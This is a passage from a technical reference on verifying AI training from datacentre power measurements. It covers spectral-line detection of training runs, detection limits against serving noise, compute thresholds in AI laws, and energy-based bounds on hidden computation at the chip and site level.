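Gravitational-wave researchers have a similar problem with interference from their own equipment, so they keep a list of known lines to disregard. A verifier could compile such a list for each site, but would need access to the hardware. The operator could also pause a job briefly, as in the pauses that can test a declaration. If the line disappears during the pause, the verifier knows to examine that job by other means.

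If an agreement allows fine-tuning or small training runs at a mixed site, any lines they produce are legitimate, but the tracker doesn't identify which job or tenant a line belongs to. Its score also doesn't measure the run's size, because it rises both when the line is stronger and when the rest of the site is quieter.

### What recordings from real sites show

The closest thing to a real test comes from the utility Dominion Energy. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes power swings of 10 to 15 megawatts that appeared on a transmission line in July 2025, just after another line went out of service. Engineers compared grid-sensor readings from several substations and traced the swings, which looked like a dangerous instability in the grid, to a data center rated at 100 megawatts. The same pattern had been there before the outage,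 which only redirected more of it onto one line.

They then examined about a year of readings, starting when the data center first received power. In the summer of 2024, its load had a line at 0.7 hertz. The 0.4-hertz line behind the July swings appeared almost a year after the start. The most common line was at 0.2 hertz. Its frequency changed continuously in December 2024 but stayed constant in 2025. Each pattern lasted at least several days.

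These readings support two of the simulation's main assumptions, that a real site's total power can contain a strong line near 1 hertz and that this line can wander. The size of the simulated swings is also plausible. A 30% drop in the dominant run's power lowers the simulated site's total by about 21%. The same drop would lower the total by about 5% in Ko and Zhu's grid study, which surrounds the AI jobs with much more steady load. Dominion's swings, at 10% to 15% of the site's rating, fall between the two.

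But Mishra and colleagues don't establish what the data center was computing. The lines look like training, but so would several of the loads that the team's decision rules misclassified. The engineers note that talking to customers helps explain such patterns but isn't practical for every site.

The 0.2-hertz line also falls below the band that the tracker searches. This may be a common problem, since *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports measured training swings with periods from one second to tens of seconds. A 0.2-hertz cycle with sharp jumps would also produce weaker lines at 0.4 and 0.6 hertz, and the tracker might follow one of those, but nobody has tested this. The verifier could also extend the band downward, but that would require longer frames, which would make a wandering line harder to follow.

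Ardestani and colleagues report that the power of a whole Meta data center swings substantially when one training job uses most of the cluster. They also show that Meta's smoothing software removed the pulses from a region-scale cluster.

None of this tests the detector. In November 2026, Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on data centers' electrical behavior and found that almost all the studies of these oscillations used artificial power profiles or ones derived from computer logs. The newer studies that use measurements to detect training, Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) and Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), measure the current drawn by a single chip. A single chip is a poor stand-in for a site here because it has no other chips to wait for. On the team's A100, the training cycle changed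 the power by only about 0.4%.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham plan to record real training on many chips with an external meter, but they don't yet have the hardware. Dominion's year of readings could allow an earlier test if the data center's operator released its job records for the same period. Researchers could then run the tracker on the readings and check whether its alarms matched the training jobs.

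## How small can a training run be before the background hides it?

No one has tested the tracker with the dominant run below 20% of peak computing power. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham lowered the run's share from 90% to 20%, with 200 five-minute recordings at each setting, and the tracker flagged every recording.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. As the dominant run shrank, the team gave the freed power to the smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, so the recordings still contained only training of some kind. At the 20% setting, each of the four fine-tuning jobs had 10% of the power. In this model, a fine-tuning job's power drops by about 80% in each cycle, compared with 30% for a training run, so each fine-tuning job would leave a line about as strong as the dominant run's. The tracker's output shows only that it found a good path, and it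 may have followed one of the fine-tuning jobs instead.

In the main simulations, a training run also replaces the serving load instead of running beside it. A further test came closer to a mixed site. Unrelated work took half of the load, and the team's three decision rules still flagged every recording. But nobody has tested a training run that makes up only 10% or 1% of the load beside a large serving fleet. Ko and Zhu, who built the training model, had little reason to include such a fleet, since they describe serving as intermittent, small in scale and housed on separate low-power equipment, which is the opposite of a mixed site.

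### Estimating the smallest visible share

The following estimate is this reference's own calculation, based on the simulation's parameters. It is the share at which a training line has as much power as the serving noise in the same frequency bin.

Let s be the run's share of the site's peak computing power. All the chips in a synchronous run dip together, so the swing is 0.30 × s. If the compute phase fills 67% of each cycle, the wave at the iteration cadence has an amplitude of

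(2/π) × 0.30 × s × sin(0.67π) = 0.164 × s

and a mean square of half the amplitude squared, or 0.0135 × s².

In the simulation, serving fluctuates by 40% of its peak power (the root mean square, or RMS, a measure of typical size) over a band 3.9 hertz wide. The tracker's bins are 0.0625 hertz wide, so the mean square in one bin is

0.40² × 0.0625 / 3.9 = 0.0026

That is for a single replica. Splitting the same serving load equally among M independent replicas divides this mean square by M. The line and the noise are then equal when

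s = √(0.0026 / (0.0135 × M)) ≈ 0.44 / √M

With 100 replicas the run needs 4.4% of the site's power, and with 10,000 it needs 0.44%.

The line's power must at least equal the noise's, but a path that stayed on a line of equal power would score about 0.5 on average, below the tracker's threshold of about 0.91. To reach the threshold without help from chance noise peaks, the line would need about twice the noise's power, which requires 1.4 times the share. Random variation in iteration length also makes the line about as wide as a bin, so only around half of its power falls in any one bin. This raises the required share by another factor of 1.4, doubling it overall.

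A deeper swing lowers the required share. If power drops by 80% at each exchange, as Jensen and colleagues reported for an H100, the share falls to three-eighths of the figures above. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three in either direction.

What counts as a replica depends on how the operator serves its models. DeepSeek's decoding units have 144 chips each. At 1.3 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the server, a 100-megawatt site holds about 77,000 chips, or 534 such units, and a training run's line equals the noise when the run uses 1.9% of the site's power. The 2,048-chip run would use 2.7%. Its line would have about twice the noise's power, which is close to the tracker's threshold even before allowing for the line's width.

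On a site ten times as large, the serving fleet is smoother in relative terms, so the smallest visible run falls to 0.6% of the site. That is still about 4,600 chips, compared with 1,450 on the smaller site. In general, if the replicas stay the same size, the smallest visible run grows as the square root of the site's size.

### When replicas fluctuate together

All of this depends on the replicas being independent. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak*, tested how much that matters by building a virtual fleet of 10,000 servers from 100 measured recordings of a chip serving a small language model. When every server used its own randomly shifted stretch of recording, the fleet's fluctuations grew as the square root of its size. They then synchronized some servers by giving them all an identical recording. The fastest changes in the fleet's power doubled with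 1% of servers synchronized, and grew 8-fold with 5%, 32-fold with 20%, and about 158-fold with all of them.

Those figures come from consumer graphics cards whose power sensors updated only about twice a second and may have averaged each reading over as much as a second. The recordings therefore lose much of the fluctuation near 1 hertz, where the tracker searches.

*From Servers to Sites* reports less smoothing than independent servers would produce. In its simulated site of 240 servers, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 0.583 for one server to 0.127 for the whole site. With fully independent servers, it would have fallen to 0.038. The 240 servers produced only as much smoothing as 21 independent ones would. The daily rise and fall of demand probably explains most of the difference, and it is too slow to affect the search for a line.

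What would matter is a shared fluctuation with a period of around a second. Suppose a fraction q of each replica's fluctuation, measured by its RMS, is common to all of them. The common part doesn't shrink as the fleet grows, and the estimate becomes

s = 0.44 × √(q² + (1 − q²) / M)

| Replicas | No shared fluctuation | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 4.6% |
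| 10,000 | 0.44% | 0.62% | 4.4% |

If a tenth of the fluctuation is shared, the smallest visible share stays near 4.4% however many replicas the operator adds. At 10,000 replicas, whether that tenth is shared changes the answer by a factor of ten. Li and colleagues list traffic surges, failovers, load rebalancing and batch jobs that start together as events that affect many servers at once. Most of these are slow or occasional, but a system that hands out requests in regular bursts could produce a faster shared rhythm. Finding out would require metering a large serving-only site several times a second.

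The background also depends on what else shares the chips. Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026), in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, simulated a site where serving has priority and queued batch jobs use whatever chips are left. Total power varied least at intermediate mixes, because waiting jobs filled the gaps that serving left. But power changes over 15 minutes stayed large, and at busy sites they were often largest at these intermediate mixes. These changes are too slow to hide a one-second line directly. Still, a verifier who set the tracker's threshold during a month of pure serving shouldn't assume that it holds after the operator adds batch work.

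### How much longer observation helps

A verifier can average the spectra of many frames. The noise power in a bin varies randomly between frames by about as much as its average, and averaging N independent frames reduces that variation by a factor of √N. The power of the line grows as s², so the smallest detectable s² falls as 1/√N, and the smallest detectable s falls as 1/N^(1/4). *Searches for Continuous-Wave Gravitational Radiation* (2022), a review of methods for finding faint, steady signals in long recordings, gives the same rule for data divided into segments of fixed length.

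The detectable share falls with the fourth root of the number of frames, so halving it always takes 16 times as long. A day has 288 times as many frames as five minutes, and the fourth root of 288 is 4.1. At best, a day of readings would lower the detectable share from 4.4% to about 1.1% for 100 replicas, and from 0.44% to about 0.11% for 10,000 replicas. A month of readings would lower it only by a further factor of 2.3.

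Averaging helps less when the training cadence drifts. To add up the line's power, the verifier has to know which frequency bin the line was in during each frame, and a very faint line can't be located in any single frame. Testing many possible paths makes it more likely that noise will be mistaken for a line. Averaging also doesn't remove a shared rhythm that is regular, because its line builds up in the same way as training's.

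Real runs may be steadier than simulated ones. The model assumes that iteration length varies by 10%, and the line's width grows with the square of that variation, so at 1% the line would be a hundred times narrower. The verifier could then use frames of nearly half an hour, each bin would contain a hundredth of the noise, and the smallest visible share would fall by a factor of ten. This would work only if the cadence stayed constant for the whole half hour, which ordinary slowdowns might prevent.

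### From shares to amounts of training

Rules on training usually count operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ of them a second at the precision common in training, and large runs might achieve 40% of that.

One percent of a 1-gigawatt site is 10 megawatts, enough for about 7,700 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each. In 90 days they would perform

7,700 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

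That is more than twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The threshold in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is 10²⁶. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Crossing such a threshold isn't itself a violation, but it brings extra obligations for the developer.

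Federal rules are still under discussion. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress has three serious bills before it. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Sacks, a former White House adviser, objects that a proposed federal cutoff is about a hundred times below the 10²⁷ operations of leading models.

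The table converts these amounts into chips running for 90 days. The right-hand columns repeat the calculation for a newer chip and a real site, the Meta site that Ardestani and colleagues described. It draws 150 megawatts and has about 83,000 chips, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. These columns assume that each chip is rated at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, approximately Nvidia's figure for the chips in its GB200 racks, and again runs at 40% utilization.

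| Training run | H100s needed | Share of a 1 GW site | Newer chips needed | Share of Meta's site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.04% | 130 | 0.15% |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 0.42% | 1,300 | 1.5% |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 4.2% | 13,000 | 15% |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 42% | 129,000 | More than the whole site |

On the gigawatt site, a training run at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes 0.42% of the power, almost exactly the smallest share that would be visible with 10,000 independent serving replicas. A run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ takes 4.2%, just below the smallest visible share when the replicas have a tenth of their fluctuation in common. A run of 10²⁷ operations is far above both visibility limits. The method should therefore suit a rule aimed at leading models, if nothing smooths the power signal before it reaches the meter. Whether it suits a rule at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ depends on properties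 of serving that nobody has measured.

Training runs would be easier to detect at Meta's site. If the site only did serving, with each rack of 72 chips as one independent replica, it would have about 1,150 replicas and a smallest visible share of 1.3%. The EU-threshold run would be slightly above that share, and the California-threshold run would be more than ten times that share.

But sites are getting much larger. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts training campuses at 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts, with 2-gigawatt sites already partly in operation. As a site grows, a fixed-size run's share of its power falls in inverse proportion to the site's size, while the smallest visible share falls only with the square root. With the newer chips and racks that fluctuate independently, a 10²⁵ run would drop below the noise at sites larger than about 220 megawatts, while a 10²⁶ run would remain visible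 at any site now planned. If the racks shared a tenth of their fluctuation, the limits would be about 50 megawatts for the 10²⁵ run and 530 megawatts for the 10²⁶ run.

The operator can also make a run harder to detect by taking longer. Half as many chips can do the same computation in 180 days instead of 90. This halves the run's share, but the extra time improves the verifier's sensitivity by only 19% (the fourth root of two). A rule that limits total operations but not time is therefore harder to check this way than one that limits the rate of computation.

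*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify thresholds. The strict limits on total training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Two proposals would also limit the rate of computing, to 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations a second. The lower figure is the full speed of 10,000 H100s, which would draw 1.3% of a gigawatt site's power. One proposal would monitor any group of chips equivalent to 16 H100s, which draw about 21 kilowatts, or 0.002% of a gigawatt feed, far too little for this method to detect.

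A meter with a 0.5% error could be wrong by 5 megawatts on a gigawatt feed. That is half the draw of the 7,700-chip run, and over 90 days it could power 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the EU threshold. The error hardly affects the search for a spectral line, which is the main advantage of looking for a periodic signal instead of a surplus in total power when the run's share is small.

Grid rules could weaken the lines of the largest runs. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, an American utility, limits regular swings in a facility's power between 0.1 and 5 hertz to 10 megawatts, measured in 0.1-hertz bins. If the limit refers to the wave's amplitude, a run with a 30% swing would reach the limit at about 61 megawatts, or 6% of a gigawatt site. An operator that smoothed a bigger run just enough to comply would still leave a 10-megawatt line, which should be visible under every assumption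 in the replica table. Stronger smoothing could remove the line.

A run of any size can also go undetected if its power swings have a frequency below the searched band, as Dominion's 0.2-hertz oscillation did. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) gives a frequency range that extends down to 0.05 hertz for training swings of tens of megawatts.

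### False alarms when the line is faint

A faint run may push the score above the threshold in only a few percent of windows, so the verifier has to distinguish it from chance. A 1% false-alarm rate produces roughly three false alarms a day, so only about one day in 18 would have none, and a 90-day watch would produce about 260.

Counting alarms over a day can reveal a run that would almost certainly be missed in any single window. If the windows are independent, ten or more false alarms should occur on fewer than one day in a thousand. A faint run that raises an alarm in 5% of windows would produce about 14 alarms a day and reach ten on roughly nine days out of ten. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tried a counting rule of this kind, and it raised two false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large run.

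Repeating the count every day at many sites brings back the problem of false alarms. A verifier with 100 sites has 36,500 site-days a year, and the ten-alarm rule would wrongly flag close to 30 of them. The team's other test, which multiplies evidence from successive windows, largely avoids this because its error limit covers the whole period of observation. But it needs a stronger signal, because its running product tends to grow only if the geometric mean of the windows' p-values is below 0.25. Without a training run, that mean is 0.37. The test will probably miss any line too faint to bring the mean below 0.25, however long the verifier watches.

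### Which run does a line belong to?

At a site where training is permitted, a verifier that finds lines still has to match each one to a declared run and investigate any left over.

The operator could help by declaring each run's cadence along with its size, but frequency alone won't separate a large number of runs. Suppose cadences are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz, and the verifier can't distinguish lines less than one bin apart. Each declared run then covers about an eighth of the range. An undeclared run has a 41% chance of falling too close to a declared one to be distinguished if there are four declared runs, and a 74% chance if there are ten.

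Each run also produces weaker lines at multiples of its cadence, which makes signals harder to attribute. When the compute phase takes up 67% of each cycle, the line at twice the cadence is about half as strong as the main one. A declared run at 0.5 hertz therefore produces a weaker line at 1 hertz, which could hide an undeclared run at that frequency. The verifier can check whether the two lines move together. If the line at 0.5 hertz shifts by 0.05 hertz, the line at 1 hertz should shift by 0.1 hertz.

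Changes in the main line's frequency also identify a run better than the frequency itself. Training software normally logs when each iteration finishes, so the verifier can work out where the line should be from minute to minute. If a fault slows a declared run by 10% for 20 minutes, its line should drop by 10% for the same 20 minutes. Restarts and pauses give more points to compare. An unrelated run has its own faults and stops at other times, so even if two runs begin at the same cadence, their lines should eventually separate. The operator supplies the logs, but the verifier can require them before revealing any meter readings, which makes it harder for the operator to adjust the logs to fit.

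Comparing sites may also help. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains that when one training job spans several campuses, the power at each follows the same iteration clock. A spectral line that drifts in step with a declared run at another campus suggests that the run is larger than declared, or that a site was left off the declaration. Such comparisons could help find a run split among groups of about 5,000 chips, which Scher and Thiergart warn about. On a gigawatt site, 5,000 H100s take 0.65% of the power, so the line might be barely visible at any single site. Averaging the spectra of ten sites would lower the smallest detectable share by a factor of about 1.8, by the same fourth-root rule, if their background noise is unrelated.

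Even a correctly matched line gives only a rough idea of a run's size. A 3-megawatt swing could come from a 10-megawatt run whose power drops by 30% or a 3.75-megawatt run whose power drops by 80%. With the H100 figures, those runs would use about 7,700 and 2,900 chips. Fine-tuning adds to the uncertainty. Under the simulation's parameters, a megawatt of fine-tuning produces a line 1.8 times as strong as a megawatt of training, so a permitted fine-tuning job could look like a training run nearly twice its size.

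The verifier could measure the swing by having the operator pause a declared run and comparing the line that disappears with the drop in average power. This test isn't available for an undeclared run, so the verifier would have to estimate the run's size from the energy that declared work doesn't explain. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same team, concludes that power draw alone limits hidden computation only weakly.

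## Does the energy total limit how much undeclared computation is possible?

A training run adds to the site's energy total even if it is too small to leave a visible spectral line, or if batteries remove the line before it reaches the meter. If every operation used the same known amount of energy, a verifier could subtract the energy used by declared work and overhead from the total, then divide the remainder by the energy per operation to get the number of undeclared operations.

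But the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham measure this variation on Nvidia's A100 chip and calculate how much hidden work it makes possible. In the calculated worst case, the energy total can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity, even with a perfect meter and a truthful account of the declared work. In a test, hidden work equal to 0.41 times the chip's full capacity passed the energy check.

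### What one operation costs

In the team's model, a chip's power is

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is everything else, such as the power the chip draws when idle. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At one picojoule each (a trillionth of a joule, or 1 pJ), they would take 312 watts.

Chips use this energy mostly when their circuits switch between 0 and 1, so r depends on how much circuitry switches for each operation:

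r = α × (C / N) × V²

C is the capacitance of the chip's logic, or how much charge its circuits hold at a given voltage. α is the fraction of that capacitance that switches in each clock cycle, N is the number of operations completed per cycle, and V is the supply voltage. Clock speed cancels out because a chip that runs twice as fast at the same voltage draws twice the switching power and does twice the work. In practice, higher clock speeds need higher voltage, so each operation uses more energy.

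To measure the spread, the team ran one matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, in 60 ways on an A100. They knew the exact number of operations because multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices takes 2 × 2,048³, or about 17 billion, whatever values the matrices contain. The table shows how much each factor changed the energy per operation with the others held fixed.

| What varied | Highest cost divided by lowest |
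|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 |
| Values of the numbers | 1.88 |
| Where the chip kept the data | 1.04 |
| Voltage | About 1.5 (an estimate, not measured) |

Number format matters most because longer numbers need more circuitry. A 2014 table reproduced by Vivienne Sze, an engineer at MIT, lists 3.7 pJ for a 32-bit floating-point multiplication, 1.1 pJ for a 16-bit one, and 0.2 pJ for an 8-bit integer multiplication.

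The values in a computation affect its energy use because a circuit uses little energy when consecutive numbers are similar. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) multiplied matrices of the same size on an A100 and found that power varied by up to 67% with their contents. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the multiplications that drew more power also ran about 4% slower, so they used about 74% more energy per operation. The same review cites *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (2024), in which power changed by nearly 40%.

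The location of the data made little difference in this test because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it. Serving can be very different, as discussed below.

### Good estimates from cooperative operators

Energy is a good guide to the amount of computation when the kind of computation is known. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) predicted the energy use of matrix programs on Nvidia's newer B200 chip. When they assumed a fixed energy per operation, their predictions were off by 5.9% on average and 25% at worst. Using counts of each kind of operation and data transfer, along with a measured voltage curve, reduced these errors to 0.7% and 2.4%.

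The team wanted to make the programs faster. A B200 doing heavy arithmetic runs at its power limit, so a program that wastes less energy can run at a higher clock speed. In one large multiplication, moving data took 17.9% of the energy with standard software and 12.6% with the team's version, and total energy fell by 5.5%. The two programs did the same arithmetic, so a software update can change the energy per operation by several percent even when the operator is honest.

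*Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* tries the reverse calculation, from energy to operations, on a small hobbyist computer with an Nvidia graphics processor. The estimate is

operations = (E − e × D − P₁ × t) / r

E is the energy used above the idle level, D is the amount of data moved to and from memory, e is the energy per unit of data, P₁ is the extra power of other components during a job, and t is the job's length. The experimenter estimated e, P₁ and r by fitting the formula to training jobs with known operation counts. The experiment used the 21 of 26 small training jobs that kept the processor busy at least 80% of the time. Each of the 200 trials used a different random split, with 14 jobs to fit the formula and seven to test it.

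The average error was 4.5%, which would be good enough for many purposes, but 59% of the trials included at least one job with an error above 10%.

All the jobs used 32-bit numbers, so the test did not cover variation in number format, the largest source of variation in the A100 measurements. The jobs were also run honestly and were similar to those used for fitting. A dishonest operator could change r without disclosing it, and Scher and Thiergart consider it unclear how closely power would then follow a chip's actual rate of work.

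### How much hidden work could fit

Kimpson, Baker and Graham ask what a verifier can conclude when the operator controls r. They make two assumptions in the verifier's favor: the meter is perfect, and other checks have confirmed that the declared work really ran in the declared number format. Over the period of observation, the chip uses energy

E = r_dec × W_dec + r_hid × W_hid + E₀

where W_dec and W_hid are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_dec and r_hid are their average energy costs, and E₀ is the overhead energy. The verifier reads E and knows W_dec.

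Hidden work can only add energy, so the verifier raises an alarm when E is higher than the declared work could explain. To avoid accusing an honest operator, it has to allow for the highest plausible cost of a declared operation, r_hi, and the highest plausible overhead. If the declared operations actually cost only r_lo, the lowest plausible amount, and the overhead was also at its minimum, some of that allowance is left over. The leftover energy buys the most hidden work if each hidden operation has the lowest possible cost, r_cov:

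W_hid ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) × W_dec + ΔE₀] / r_cov

ΔE₀ is the gap between the highest and lowest plausible overhead energy. Dividing both sides by the number of operations the chip could perform at full speed in the declared format gives the energy limit as a fraction of capacity:

energy limit = h × (r_hi − r_lo) / r_cov + ΔP₀ / (r_cov × F_max)

Here h is the fraction of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, ΔP₀ is the gap in overhead power, and F_max is the chip's top speed in the declared format. The first term grows with h, because more declared work means a larger allowance. The second term remains even if the chip has no declared work.

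Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the period, leaving at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, then

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

The largest amount of hidden work that the energy total can't exclude, which the team calls β, is the smaller of the two limits.

### The result for one A100

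The measured energy for declared work in 16-bit numbers ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation. To find r_cov, the team added known amounts of extra work to a fixed job and measured how much the energy rose. Extra operations in 8-bit integers used the least energy, about 0.53 pJ each, and the team set r_cov to 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty.

The energy added by an extra operation is lower than the total energy divided by the number of operations, because the chip draws its idle power anyway. Using the average would have overstated the energy that hidden work needs, and so set the bound on that work too low.

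Idle power ranged from 62.9 watts on a cold chip to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. With a 5% allowance for sensor error at each end, ΔP₀ is 41.2 watts. According to Nvidia's specifications, an A100 runs 8-bit integer operations at twice the speed of 16-bit ones, so γ is 2.

With these values, the energy limit is

h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) = 2.14h + 0.26

and the capacity limit is 2 × (1 − h).

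| Capacity used by declared work (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

As utilization rises, the chip has less free time but more unexplained energy. The most undeclared computation is possible where these two limits meet, at h = 0.42. The result can exceed 1 because the scale counts 16-bit capacity. The declared work leaves 58% of the chip's time free, and the chip can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in that time.

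A chip can look busy all day and still be near the worst case in this calculation, because h measures useful speed as a fraction of the published maximum, and large training runs typically reach only about 40% of that maximum. The last rows are more encouraging for a verifier, because a chip that is provably busy with declared work has little capacity left for anything else.

The energy total may also limit hidden training more tightly than hidden arithmetic in general. Kimpson, Baker and Graham doubt that anyone could train a frontier model in 8-bit integers. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, r_cov rises to 0.76 pJ, γ falls to 1, and the worst case drops from 1.16 to 0.66. That reduction may not apply to newer chips, because DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in an 8-bit floating-point format. The A100 doesn't support 8-bit floating point, but the H100 runs it at twice its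 16-bit speed.

Watching for longer doesn't lower any of these figures, because the unknown cost of an operation can stay at the same value throughout.

The calculated worst case may be too pessimistic because it sets every unknown to its least favorable value at once, and real workloads may not be able to do that. The team therefore tested how much hidden work would pass the energy check on another A100. The largest amount was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, with declared work using 21.6%. The formula gives 0.72 at that utilization, so the true limit there is between 0.41 and 0.72. Using the speeds the team's own programs reached, instead of Nvidia's published speeds, also lowers the overall worst case to 0.91.

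The bound of 1.16 could also be too low for conditions other than those measured. The team had no permission to set the A100's clock speed, which stayed within about 3% of one value while they measured the declared operations. An operator can choose from a much wider range of speeds, which would widen the range of energy the operations use and could raise the bound.

### What more knowledge would do

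The team then calculates how far the bound falls as the verifier learns more. Each row of the table adds to what the verifier knows in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows | Largest hidden work |
|---|---|
| The energy total and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| That hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two measured transformer blocks | 0.071 |
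| That the chip was never in its cold idle state | 0.059 |

The bound falls most in absolute terms when the verifier reruns the declared work on its own hardware. The verifier can then use one measured energy per operation for the actual code and data, instead of allowing for anything from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. The remaining uncertainty is the difference between its chips and the operator's. Three more A100s matched the first to within 2% or 3%, and the team allows 0.05 pJ for this difference. Chips from different manufacturers might need an allowance of 0.2 pJ, which would raise the bound from 0.34 to 0.54.

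No verifier can meet this condition today, because the second run has to use the same clock speed as the first, and verifiers have no reliable way to confirm that speed. A chip could report its clock speed in a form the operator can't forge, the site could lock its chips to one speed, or an antenna near the rack might pick up the clock's radio emissions, but none of these methods is ready for use. If the clock speed is unknown, differences in voltage could change the energy the work uses by a factor of about 1.5, and running the work again would lower the bound on undeclared computation only to about 1.

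Running the work again also requires the operator's code and data. Baker and colleagues would rerun it inside a small cluster of chips that both sides have secured, which nobody has built yet. Even the first row of the table requires another way to confirm that the declared work ran and that it used the declared format, since a power meter can't establish either.

The drop to 0.071 depends on how much energy each hidden operation is assumed to use. The lowest-energy operations in the earlier experiment multiplied zeros, which computes nothing useful. For a more realistic figure, the team measured a transformer block, one of the repeated layers that make up a language model. They took the block from Pythia-6.9B, an openly available model, converted it mainly to 8-bit integers and ran it on real text. An extra operation used 2.54 pJ in one configuration and 3.21 pJ in another. At a cautious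 value of 2.53 pJ, the same leftover energy could power only a fifth as many hidden operations as at 0.51 pJ.

The team presents this as a case study and doesn't claim that all useful work uses at least 2.53 pJ per operation. The measured blocks were also running a trained model, not training one. Without a similar measurement of a training step, it's hard to know how well 0.071 applies to the hidden training run a verifier is looking for.

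The last step is small but easier to justify. A chip that works throughout the period can't be in the cold state that gave the lowest idle reading, so ΔP₀ falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. The bound is then 0.059, and overhead still accounts for about 70% of it. If the verifier could measure the overhead directly through a trusted channel, the bound would be about 0.030.

### Why these figures don't scale up to a mixed site

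Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured one chip at a time and warn that they have no version of the formula for many chips that share power and cooling, so multiplying a one-chip figure by the number of chips may not be valid. In 90 days, 0.41 of an A100's capacity is about 10²¹ operations. Multiplying that by 10,000 chips would give 10²⁵, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

One obstacle is that the operator decides which chips do the declared work. Suppose two A100s have enough declared work to fill half their combined capacity. If each has its own meter and the verifier knows that one chip did all the declared work, the formula allows hidden work equal to 0.26 of one chip's capacity. If the declared work was split evenly, the formula allows hidden work equal to the full capacity of both chips.

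With one meter for both chips, the uneven split also leaves room for two chips' worth of undeclared computation, because the energy allowance for the busy chip could have powered hidden work on the other. The amount of undeclared computation possible therefore changes by a factor of nearly eight depending on where the meters are and what the verifier knows about the schedule. Facility meters likewise combine thousands of chips, often of several types, and a scheduler may move the declared work between them every hour.

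Shared cooling adds more uncertainty. The 41.2 watts covers only the chip's idle power, but a verifier at the site feed also has to subtract the power used by the cooling plant and all the other equipment. Baker and colleagues point out that each additional kind of equipment behind the meter adds its own error. A shared cooling plant is especially hard to subtract because its power depends on every tenant's load.

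Suppose cooling and electrical losses take about 10 megawatts of a 100-megawatt feed, and the verifier can narrow them down only to a range 2 megawatts wide. Over 90 days, 2 megawatts could power 3 × 10²⁵ operations at 0.51 pJ each, or 6 × 10²⁴ at 2.53 pJ, if the site had enough free chips. The first amount is above the EU threshold and the second is below it. Uncertainty about the chips' declared work would add to the 2 megawatts, and would usually be much larger.

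Energy per operation varies far more in serving than in the matrix multiplications in the A100 experiments. For an H100 chip, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses values of 0.52 pJ for a 16-bit operation and 11.68 pJ for each bit fetched from memory. Fetching one 16-bit parameter therefore takes about 187 pJ, as much as 360 operations. When a model answers a single request, it uses each parameter for only two operations, one multiplication and one addition, so the total is about 94 pJ per operation. With 100 requests in a batch, the chip fetches the parameter once and uses it for all of them, which reduces the total to about 1.5 pJ per operation.

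The same energy could therefore support about 65 times as many serving operations with large batches as with single requests. A verifier who didn't know the batch sizes would have to make a very large allowance for declared serving. Records of how many tokens the site produced would reduce that allowance because they measure the work directly, but those records come from the operator.

### Counting busy chips instead

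Baker and colleagues use "compute accounting" to mean checking that declared work explains most of the computation a site could have done. One way to do this is to convert energy into operations. They suggest that a power reading may give only a "menu of options", such as one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was serving. The operator would then have to produce results that match one of the options.

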